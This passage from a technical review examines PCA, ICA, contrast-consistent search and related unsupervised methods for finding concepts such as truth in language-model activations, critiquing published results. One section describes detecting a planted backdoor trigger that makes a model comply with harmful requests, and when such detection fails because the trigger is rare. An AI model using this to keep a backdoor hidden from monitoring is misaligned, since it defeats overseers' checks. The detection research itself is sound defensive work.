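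In theory, PCA has a real advantage only when it is also fitted to a large number of unlabelled activations. The SAE probes come closest to testing this, and their results are discouraging. But a probe on the 20 leading principal components avoids a problem that SAE probes face, which is that their directions must be selected from a dictionary of 16,000 to a million, and with ten labels some of those will differ between the classes by chance. A direct test would fit PCA to perhaps 100,000 unlabelled activations from Gemma-2-9B, then compare a probe on the leading components with a full-rank probe with a well-chosen penalty, using the same 113 datasets and 10 to 100 labels.

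## Experiments that look for a concept without using labels

Researchers who look for a concept without labels usually write contrast pairs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and apply PCA to the differences. They do this because PCA on ordinary text may rank the concept far below topic and grammar. In most published tests, the concept is truth. A method that finds truth without labels might reveal what a model represents as true, even where people can't check its answers.

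### From contrast pairs to a direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the procedure that most later work follows. It starts from a list of yes-or-no questions:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One of the two texts is true, but nobody has to say which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, xᵢ⁺ for "Yes" and xᵢ⁻ for "No".
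3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every xᵢ⁺ and the average "No" activation from every xᵢ⁻.
4. Subtract the "No" activation of each pair from the "Yes" activation, which leaves one difference Dᵢ per question.
5. Take the first principal component of the differences.
6. Decide which end of the component means that the answer is yes.

A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part cᵢ for the content of the question, a part u for the answer word and a part t for truth:

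xᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + u + sᵢt

xᵢ⁻ = cᵢ − u − sᵢt

Here sᵢ is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Step 3 removes the answer word, which would otherwise be the most obvious difference within every pair, and step 4 removes the content. With s̄ for the average of sᵢ, the result is

Dᵢ = 2(sᵢ − s̄)t

All the remaining variation lies along t, so PCA returns the truth direction. Real differences also contain noise and anything else that distinguishes the two texts.

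Pairing is a weak form of supervision. The researcher labels no questions but chooses how the two texts in each pair differ, which removes most of the variation that PCA would otherwise find first. The method also works best when about half the answers are yes, because the variance along t is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels.

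Step 6 needs a little more information to choose the component's sign, since a component and its negative fit equally well. Burns and colleagues tried both signs on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. In practice, if the component sorts 70% of questions correctly, a majority vote over 11 labelled questions picks the right sign about 92% of the time.

### When the order within each pair is known

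Software for steering language models often applies PCA to pairs in which the researcher knows which text shows the concept, such as an honest and a dishonest answer. All the differences then point roughly the same way:

Dᵢ = δ + eᵢ

where δ is the mean difference and eᵢ varies from pair to pair. Ordinary PCA begins by subtracting the mean, which here removes δ, the very thing the researcher is looking for.

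Random sign flips prevent this. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe reversing each difference with probability 1/2 before running PCA. The mean is then close to zero, and δ adds ‖δ‖² to the variance along its own direction. *EasySteer* (2025) gets the same effect without randomness by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both activations. Every pair then contributes Dᵢ/2 and −Dᵢ/2, so the mean is exactly zero. It then chooses the sign of the resulting direction by checking which class has the larger average projection.

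However, the flips discard the order of each pair. When that order is known, averaging the differences gives δ. PCA returns something close to δ only if ‖δ‖² exceeds the variance of everything else that differs within pairs. *Dialz* (2025), another steering toolkit, still uses PCA by default. Its version builds on Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), a PCA method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For pairs with a known order, the mean difference seems the better default.

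### Contrast-consistent search and the first component

PCA was a secondary method for Burns and colleagues. Their main one, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels. If p(x) is the probe's probability that text x is true, CCS minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The minimum stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

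CCS and PCA turn out to look for nearly the same thing. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, project the normalised activations of a pair on a direction and call the results X and Y. Both have mean zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

This variance is large when the projections are far from zero (confidence) and have opposite signs (consistency). PCA on the differences maximises this variance.

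Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The averages below cover five models and exclude a sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Uses labels to find the direction | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | – | 67.2% |
| First principal component | No | 70.1% |
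| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

PCA scored within about a point of CCS but 13.6 points below logistic regression. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, 600 of them for training, so labels were not especially scarce.

In a separate test with fewer pairs, CCS sometimes did well with only one pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets. For this test, the researchers used the prompt on which each model's own answers were most accurate, a choice that requires labels.

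#### How easy were the datasets?

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* re-analyzes CCS and adds a baseline of random directions, which the original paper lacked. Without any training, these directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, again with the sign chosen afterwards. One of the developers of CCS replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth.

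That 75% also tells us something about the data. If the variance other than truth is spread over many directions, a random direction has an average accuracy of about

1/2 + arctan(r)/π

where r² is the variance along the truth direction divided by the total variance in all the others. An accuracy of 75% requires r = 1. By this rough calculation, truth accounted for about half of all the variation in the pair differences. PCA could hardly miss it.

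The re-analysis also ran CCS 20 times, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy barely fell. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first CCS direction lowered the accuracy of a new probe only from 92% to 91%. Removing the mean-difference direction instead lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

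These results are compatible, because a direction can classify well even if most of it is unrelated to the concept. The squared cosines between the mean difference and 20 orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, so they average at most 1/20. In the two-cluster model with a signal of θ = 50, a direction with a squared cosine of 1/20 classifies 94% of examples correctly.

### The most prominent feature wins

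If truth is no longer the largest difference within pairs, these methods find something else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, first show that the CCS loss cannot prevent this. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both parts of the loss zero, so truth is only one of many properties that minimize the loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent all of these properties, or that training would find them.

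In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. With the standard prompts, PCA, CCS and k-means clustering all recovered the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means now separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights.

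In a more realistic version, each prompt stated that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, which involved classifying texts by topic, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half the CCS runs learned her opinion.

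#### How a shared word survives subtraction

It is odd that the banana experiment worked at all. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so subtraction should remove it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". In the simplified model, this adds bᵢw to xᵢ⁺ and subtracts it from xᵢ⁻, where bᵢ is 1 for banana and −1 for shed. With balanced answers and words, the normalised difference becomes

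Dᵢ = 2sᵢt + 2bᵢw

If t and w are at right angles, the first component points along whichever is longer, so PCA finds the distractor instead of truth even when the distractor is only slightly stronger.

Truth is still present, but as the second component. The plots by Farquhar and colleagues are consistent with this: the three leading components grouped the data strongly by "banana" and "shed" and more weakly by sentiment. A researcher who kept several components and had a few labels could still find the right one.

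*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly finds that CCS is unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single contrastive feature. It reformulates the search as an eigenvalue problem that can return several features.

Bayesian PCA might be useful here because it can choose the number of components automatically. None of these experiments used it, and all of them fixed the number in advance. If it kept two or more components of the pair differences, that would suggest, without labels, that the pairs differ in more than the intended concept, though the researcher still wouldn't know which component is the concept.

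### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy that also needs no labels. They average the two activations of each pair. In the simplified model this average is cᵢ, which includes the distracting word but neither the answer nor its truth. They then use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages, ideally into one cluster for banana and one for shed, and normalise the "positive" and "negative" activations separately within each cluster. Since bᵢ is the same throughout a cluster, this removes bᵢw and leaves the truth term.

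The method was tested on Mistral-7B with different pairs of random words, and again with Alice's opinion. Another test used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes popular misconceptions. The table gives accuracies on the intended concept.

| Test | PCA | PCA, clustered | CCS | CCS, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting words | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
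| Alice's opinion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| CommonClaim, "literal" prompt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Clustering narrowed the gap between PCA and logistic regression from 43 points to 13 in the test with distracting words, but hardly helped PCA in the test with Alice's opinion. On CommonClaim, changing the prompt improved accuracy more than changing the method. Telling the model to interpret each claim literally and watch for common myths raised PCA's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79, two points below logistic regression.

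Some of the original failures also look less general than they did in 2023. Alice's opinion misled the probes less in these models than in Chinchilla, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the failure in any of three models when her opinion was implicit.

With few pairs, clustering can remove the truth term along with the distraction. The algorithm accepts clusters of as few as five pairs. If the answers are balanced and unrelated to the clusters, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the pairs in a five-pair cluster have the same answer. The truth term is then constant within the cluster, so normalising removes it.

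### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, half the examples are true, and every question has an answer the model could know. They built datasets without these advantages and tested PCA, CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. They also trained supervised probes on the correct labels as an upper bound for comparison.

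#### Competing features

For one dataset, the researchers showed the model two solutions to a school maths problem and added a feature unrelated to which was right. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. We'd expect this if the effect on accuracy depends on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

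The competing features in the other datasets occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about correctness, PCA's predictions still agreed more with political leaning. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

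#### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

The formula for Dᵢ implies that the variance along the truth direction is 25 times smaller when 99% of the answers are the same than when they are balanced, and zero when all of them are the same. The results on maths problems only partly fit this. Compared with training on balanced data, PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Perhaps the model represented some wrong solutions as closer to true than others, so its activations still varied along the truth direction. But that wouldn't explain why PCA failed when every solution was correct.

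Another task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, PCA's AUC was at most 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so labels from an easy, unrelated task were more useful there than unlabelled examples of the real one. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, attributes the low scores on balanced data to distracting features such as answer length.

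The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. The supervised probe did, because the researchers had trained it to output 0.5 for them. All the unsupervised methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and CCS mainly learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.

#### Which remedies helped

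Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve PCA or CCS when a professor endorsed one of the solutions. Combining many principal components, instead of using only the first, was more promising. Canavan and colleagues combined the first 128 or 256 and tried two ways of weighting them. One gives a component a positive weight if it mostly agrees with the current ensemble and a negative weight otherwise. The other gives more weight to components with a higher AUC on the labelled number comparisons. A component with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

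Ensembles of PCA components were the only methods whose predictions on LIAR followed factual correctness more than political leaning. They did not solve the same problem for the online comments, and no method did well on all three challenges. Still, the result on LIAR supports the idea that the leading components can contain the right concept even when the first one does not.

### When the concept is rare

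Contrast pairs make a concept common by design, but researchers can't write pairs for a concept they don't expect. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested PCA on a language model with a planted trigger phrase that made it comply with harmful requests. They collected 313 harmful prompts and wrote a similar harmless version of each. For every prompt, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector, taken at the point where the model begins its answer.

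When they fitted PCA to these prompts together with 313 copies of the harmful ones that contained the trigger, the first two components separated the prompts with the trigger from those without. When they included only 10 prompts with the trigger, the first two components no longer separated the two groups.

The trigger adds less variance when a smaller share of prompts contains it, which may explain this result. In the variance formula for a mixture, p(1 − p) is 0.22 with 313 triggered prompts among 939, but 0.015 with 10 among 636, so the trigger adds about one-fourteenth as much variance in the smaller set. Half the prompts in that set are harmful, so p(1 − p) for harmfulness is 0.25, and the trigger would have to shift the activations about four times as far as harmfulness does to add more variance. The 10 examples may also have been too few to pass the detection threshold from random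 matrix theory. This test can't separate the two explanations because it covered only the first two components.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which PCA's F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when only 1% of the examples were positive. F1 combines the share of positives that a detector finds with the share of its flagged examples that are positive. Most of the drop could come from the metric, because the same detector can have a much lower F1 when positives are rare. For example, a detector that finds 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.045 when 1% of the examples are positive.

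The score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fell from 0.702 to 0.239 on the same benchmark. A detector that finds 55% of positives and wrongly flags 3% of negatives would show almost the same drop, so the SAEs may simply have produced fewer false positives.

### PCA against supervised detectors

Beaglehole and colleagues compared LAT with supervised methods on a wider range of concepts, including hallucinations, harmful requests and toxic language. The supervised methods were logistic regression, linear regression and the recursive feature machine (RFM), a nonlinear predictor from which the researchers extract the directions that most affect its output. These are the F1 scores on Llama-3.1-8B, using the best single layer:

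| Dataset and concept | LAT (PCA) | Logistic regression | Linear regression | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| HaluEval, transfer to general hallucinations | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| FAVA, hallucinations | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| ToxicChat, toxic language | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
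| TruthGen, untruthful answers | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On the HaluEval answers, LAT classified 77.3% correctly and logistic regression 92.8%. The supervised methods had more than a thousand labelled examples, so this comparison is of little use to a researcher with a few dozen. LAT's performance also varied widely between models. On AgentHarm, its F1 was 0.67 with this model but 0.03 with Gemma-2-9B, where logistic regression scored 0.74.

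The transfer test is the most favourable to PCA. The researchers found directions using hallucinated answers to questions and applied them to hallucinations in general. LAT had an F1 of 0.63, far above logistic regression and slightly above linear regression. Logistic regression still classified 71% of these examples correctly, compared with LAT's 80%, so its low F1 suggests that it flagged too few hallucinations. Its threshold may have transferred badly even if its direction was good. Comparing the methods by AUC would show whether the threshold or the direction was the problem.

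These detection tables don't include the mean difference, which Beaglehole and colleagues used only for steering. The tables therefore don't show whether PCA on pairs with a known order ever detects a concept better than averaging the differences does.

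## Annotation studies of whether the components have a nameable meaning

In annotation studies, researchers fit components to ordinary text, try to name each one from the inputs with the most extreme projections on it, and then test the name. This reverses the order of the contrast-pair experiments, in which researchers chose a concept first and then looked for its direction.

### Scoring a description

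OpenAI published an automatic test in 2023 that many later studies adapted:

1. Run a lot of text through the network and find the passages with the largest projections on the direction.
2. Show a few of these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what the direction responds to.
3. Give a second model only the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the projection at every token.
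4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual projections.

A correlation of 1 means that the description predicts the projections perfectly, and 0 means that it is useless.

A description can fit the passages that activate a direction most strongly and still be wrong about the direction. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines an SAE direction that Neuronpedia, a public website of such directions, labels as positive affirmations and encouragement. The direction's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. Changing the woman to a man lowered it to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games scored 40.75. Liu and Han think the direction is closer to female-centred narrative. But changing the hobbies lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so their description is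 probably incomplete too.

Even random directions get plausible names, likely because activations form clusters of similar words and topics. The most extreme projections on any direction probably come from a few of these clusters, so the annotator sees a real theme that has little to do with the examples whose projections are less extreme.

### PCA, ICA and SAEs on the same test

In 2023, researchers used this test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to compare directions from sparse coding (the approach behind SAEs), PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for projections whose distributions are far from Gaussian. Single neurons and random directions served as baselines.

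In a layer with 2,048 neurons, sparse coding scored highest, and neither PCA nor ICA scored higher than the neurons themselves. About the first 30 principal components were easy to explain, but the later ones were no easier than neurons. This is mildly encouraging for someone with little data, who would keep only the leading components anyway, but those 30 components were computed from a large sample.

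The researchers also found that the score can be misleading. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, sparse coding beat the plain coordinates on top passages alone and on random passages alone, but not when they combined the two. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers. A description like "numbers" then produces a good correlation because it separates the top passages from the random ones, even if it predicts nothing about the differences between tokens within a passage.

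Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, repeated the comparison on the larger Gemma 2 models, using prompts about facts. On the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE directions scored about 0.64 on average, roughly twice as high as ICA. ICA was the best baseline, ahead of PCA and random directions. Chen and colleagues fitted PCA and ICA to as much data as the SAEs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the gap.

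Part of the gap may arise because an SAE's encoder sets weak responses to zero, while a PCA or ICA score is a plain projection with noise at every token. Suppose a concept is present at 1% of tokens and shifts the projection by 4.5 noise standard deviations. A description that identified all these tokens correctly would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the projection. If we subtract 3 noise standard deviations from the projection and set negative values to zero, the correlation rises to 0.84 with the same direction and description.

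This can't be the whole explanation. In the 2023 comparison, the sparse-coding directions still did better than neurons and random directions after the researchers removed the cutoff, and adding a cutoff to random directions hardly helped.

### Why ICA can separate what PCA mixes

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, explain ICA through its original use, separating sounds. Several microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same sources, and ICA estimates the sources from the recordings. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. The least Gaussian directions are therefore the best candidates for unmixed sources.

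ICA begins by whitening the activations. It computes the principal components and divides each score by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. PCA has nothing more to say at this point, because every rotation of the whitened data has the same covariance. ICA picks a rotation by looking at the shape of the distributions. One measure of shape is the excess kurtosis of a projection y with mean zero:

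E[y⁴] / E[y²]² − 3

This is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a projection that is usually near zero but occasionally very large.

In the earlier example of two independent concepts whose directions are 60 degrees apart, the principal axes are proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so each PCA score mixes the two concepts equally. If each concept is present in 1% of activations, its strength has an excess kurtosis of 95, while each mixed score has half that, 47.5. Rotating the whitened scores by 45 degrees separates the concepts and raises both values back to 95. ICA can find this rotation without labels, even if the original directions aren't at right angles.

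ICA can also find concepts that are too rare for PCA. In the earlier example with 100,000 activations, a concept present in 1% of them shifted the activations by 4.5 noise standard deviations but added too little variance for PCA to detect. The excess kurtosis along its direction is about 2.6, compared with 0 for pure noise, so a search for non-Gaussian directions could detect it.

Whether the method works depends on how the concepts are distributed. It cannot separate two concepts whose strengths are Gaussian, because every rotation gives the same distribution. A concept present in about 21% of activations has an excess kurtosis of zero, so a search based on kurtosis would miss it. Concepts that tend to occur together violate the method's assumption that concepts are independent.

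#### ICA on 100 activations

Whitening causes a serious problem when activations are scarce. Suppose we whiten 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions and keep all 99 dimensions that they span. Every whitened activation then has a squared length of 99, and every pair has a dot product of −1. These numbers are the same whatever texts we started with, so apart from a rotation, the whitened data contains no information about the network.

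The direction with the highest kurtosis in such data separates one activation from the rest. Of the 100 activations, that one scores about 9.9 and the others score −0.1, so the excess kurtosis is 95. A real concept present in 1% of activations would give the same value, and an annotator could easily name the component after the one text it responds to.

A researcher with 100 activations would have to reduce them to perhaps 5 or 10 principal components before using ICA. ICA might then separate concepts that PCA had mixed, but it couldn't recover information that PCA had discarded.

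Published studies avoid the problem by using far more data. Musil and Mareček put each of 250,000 words into a short prompt asking for its meaning, recorded one activation per prompt from a Llama 3 model, and reduced the activations to 512 or 1,024 principal components before running ICA. GPT-4o then named each component from 30 words at one end of it. The names included more than 20 languages, more than 15 kinds of geographical object and more than 40 topics related to coding. No one tested the names on new words, so this is more of a demonstration than an evaluation. Musil and Mareček warn that ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, and that some will contain only noise if the data has fewer sources.

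### The ICA Lens audit

Liu and Han argue that earlier studies underestimated ICA because standard software often fails to converge on activations. Their version first scales every activation to length one so that a few very long activations don't dominate. They accept a fit if at least 95% of the components have stopped changing. Otherwise, they halve the number of components and refit.

They fitted each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base separately, using one million activations from a collection of 10,000 documents. Convergence does not show that there is enough data. With scaled activations and the strict stopping rule, ICA converged on 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers with 1,000 activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions of each activation, and on 8 layers with a million.

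#### 150 random components

For the audit, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model. An annotator proposed a label for each component, then wrote some sentences that should activate it and some that should not. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.4 in a sentence about going outside after finishing homework, and −1.0 when the annotator replaced "after" with "when". The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so only the size of the score matters.

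The annotators gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label, and 8 remained unclear. A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 and found that they fully supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. The second expert could see the original labels and suggest better ones, so the two judgements were not independent.

Writing sentences that could prove a label wrong tests it much better than reading the top examples. But the audit covers only ICA components. Without labeling random directions or principal components in the same way, we can't tell how much of the 85% success rate is due to ICA.

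The components that are easiest to name may also be the simplest. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs to produce its response, and found a correlation of −0.41 to −0.50 between this number and kurtosis. The least Gaussian components therefore tend to respond to single words or short phrases, which are easy to recognise in a list of examples. A component for something like deception would probably depend on a longer context and be harder to name.

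Annotators must also remember that the network has processed only the text up to the token in question. In one passage, "first a bank with counters" (a financial bank) comes shortly before "then a bank of earth". GPT-2 hasn't yet processed "of earth" when it reaches the second "bank", and its finance components respond to that word too. This looks like a mistake to a human who has read the whole phrase.

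#### Scores against SAEs and PCA

Liu and Han tested the components as probe inputs by selecting the few that best separated two classes in labelled training examples and fitting a linear probe to them. On average over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. This may be because PCA spreads a concept over several components, so a probe that can use only one or two captures just part of it.

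Liu and Han also removed the components most associated with one class and measured how much the probes for that class and for other classes changed. ICA was more selective than the SAEs when they removed a small or medium number of components, but the SAEs were competitive or better when they removed a large number. Liu and Han warn against relying on this measure alone because it is sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

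These results look better for ICA than those of Chen and colleagues, though both studies found that ICA did better than PCA. The studies used different parts of the network and different versions of ICA, and the missing cutoff doesn't affect a probe the way it affects a description score.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Factor analysis is probabilistic PCA with a separate noise variance for each coordinate. A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions and fits a separate model in each. In region k,

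x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre and the columns of Wₖ are its directions of variation.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They set the rank to 10 in every region to balance detail against computation, so these fits don't test automatic choice of rank.

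The data was abundant overall, but with 32,000 regions, the average region gets only about 3,100 activations, fewer than Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Rare behaviour is also a problem because the model may have no region for it. Shafran and colleagues note that an activation unlike the training data may end up in the nearest region even if it fits badly there.

#### What the annotators saw

GPT-5-mini read 25 texts typical of each sampled region and judged whether they shared a narrow pattern, such as one word, or a broad theme, such as films. For each direction, it then read the 12 highest-scoring and 12 lowest-scoring texts and judged whether each group shared a meaning or a feature of form, such as punctuation. Gemma's regions were mostly about particular words when there were many regions, while Llama's stayed mostly thematic even with 32,000.

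Three people checked 29 of the region labels and agreed with each other and with GPT-5-mini every time. Agreement between people was much lower for 58 directions, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.29 means they agreed on about 65% of the labels. Agreement between people and GPT-5-mini was somewhat higher, at 0.44.

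Annotators could also answer that there was no pattern, but they rarely did. I don't think this is good evidence that the individual directions are meaningful. Rotating the columns of Wₖ doesn't change the fit, so the 10 directions the annotators saw were arbitrary. If nearly all of them had a theme, nearly all of another arbitrary set probably would too. The names may reflect something about the region and the subspace, but they don't single out these directions. Shafran and colleagues also regard the subspace, rather than the single direction, as the meaningful unit.

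They therefore compared the mixtures with SAEs using a different test. For 50 activations per method, they split each activation into the parts the method uses to rebuild it and calculated what share of the total length came from interpretable parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

However, the two methods had to meet different standards. A mixture rebuilds an activation from two parts, the region's centre and the position within the region. The position counted as interpretable if the nearest activations shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked. An SAE uses many parts, and each counted as interpretable only if its existing Neuronpedia description matched the text. Some of those descriptions are wrong, as the example of the passionate woman suggests.

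A centre is also easy to name if all the texts in its region contain the same word, and simple k-means clustering would produce such centres too. Shafran and colleagues compared the mixtures with k-means only on how accurately they rebuilt activations, and k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error.

Related regions tend to lie close together. For 61% of 670 regions, at least one of the three nearest neighbours shared the region's theme, and for 20% all three did. A broad concept such as emotion is therefore often spread over several regions, and someone who named the regions one at a time would miss it.

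#### Finding a variable in the network

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the components can isolate a variable that the network uses. In the first benchmark, RAVEL, the variables are facts about a city, such as its continent. Researchers copy part of the activation for one city into a prompt about another. If they have isolated the right part, the model's answer about the continent changes while its other answers stay the same. The second benchmark, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

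The fits for this test were much smaller, with 25 to 250 regions and ranks of 10 to 50. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) then used labelled examples to select the relevant components. The table gives accuracies, including those for DBM on its own. DAS, the strongest supervised method, learns the directions themselves from labels.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
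| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

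The mixtures beat SAEs in every row and PCA in all but one. They beat DAS only on continents, by at most 1.5 points. Shafran and colleagues report the best result from several combinations of rank and number of regions, which may favour the mixtures slightly.

The most relevant result for Bayesian PCA is in the appendix, where a single factor analysis model, without any regions, did as well as the mixture on RAVEL. It therefore beat ordinary PCA by 7 to 16 points with the same low rank as the mixture. One possible reason is that factor analysis has a separate noise variance for each coordinate, so it can treat a large variance in one coordinate as noise, whereas PCA follows it. Bayesian PCA assumes equal noise in every coordinate, so it wouldn't share this advantage.

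The single model scored only about 35% on answer position with both language models. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for using separate regions. But PCA has no regions either, and it scored 78% and 74%, so the single model's low rank may better explain its low score.

#### Steering towards a region

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

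x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

Each continuation began with "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the intended concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The mixtures' median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, did better than all the unsupervised methods.

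The scores were low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, the averages were 0.24 for the mixtures and 0.195 for the SAEs. Text generated with the mixtures matched the concept more closely but was usually less fluent.

The mixtures also steered better than the mean difference in most settings. The mean-difference directions came from 72 examples with a concept and 72 without, so this is some evidence that unsupervised methods work better when labels are few, though the comparison may have favoured the mixtures. The mean difference had to steer towards concepts described by SAE labels, while the mixtures steered towards their own regions, which may have been easier targets. The steering also used only the mixtures' centres, which are averages of similar activations, so we can infer little from this result about PCA-like directions.

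### PCA on a few hundred averages

Researchers sometimes apply PCA to a small set of averaged activations. To study the characters a language model can play, for example, they ask it to answer in roles such as a pirate or an accountant, then average the activations over many answers for each role. One such set has 275 roles, each averaged over roughly a thousand answers. Researchers have built similar averages for emotions.

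The number of vectors is small, but each one is far less noisy than a single activation. Suppose d = 4,096 and the thousand answers for each role are independent. Averaging divides the noise variance by 1,000. The PCA threshold for 275 averages is then

√(4,096/275) / 1,000 ≈ 0.004

in units of the noise variance of a single answer. If we ran PCA on all 275,000 answers separately, the threshold would be about 0.12. Averaging therefore lets PCA detect differences between roles with about one-thirtieth of the variance.

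This advantage comes from knowing which answers belong to the same role, and that knowledge is a form of labelling. The choice of roles also determines what can vary, so a set with many professions and few villains will produce different components from one with many villains and few professions. Averaging removes only what is unrelated to the role, so if pirates always talk about ships, ships will be part of the pirate vector.

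Researchers name a component by looking at which roles are at its two ends. When there are few vectors, they can easily see a meaning that isn't there. Suppose a component is meaningless, and a researcher compares it with 50 unrelated properties of the roles, such as age or formality. With 275 roles, the strongest of the 50 correlations will typically be about 0.15. With 20 roles, it will be about 0.5, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real relationship.

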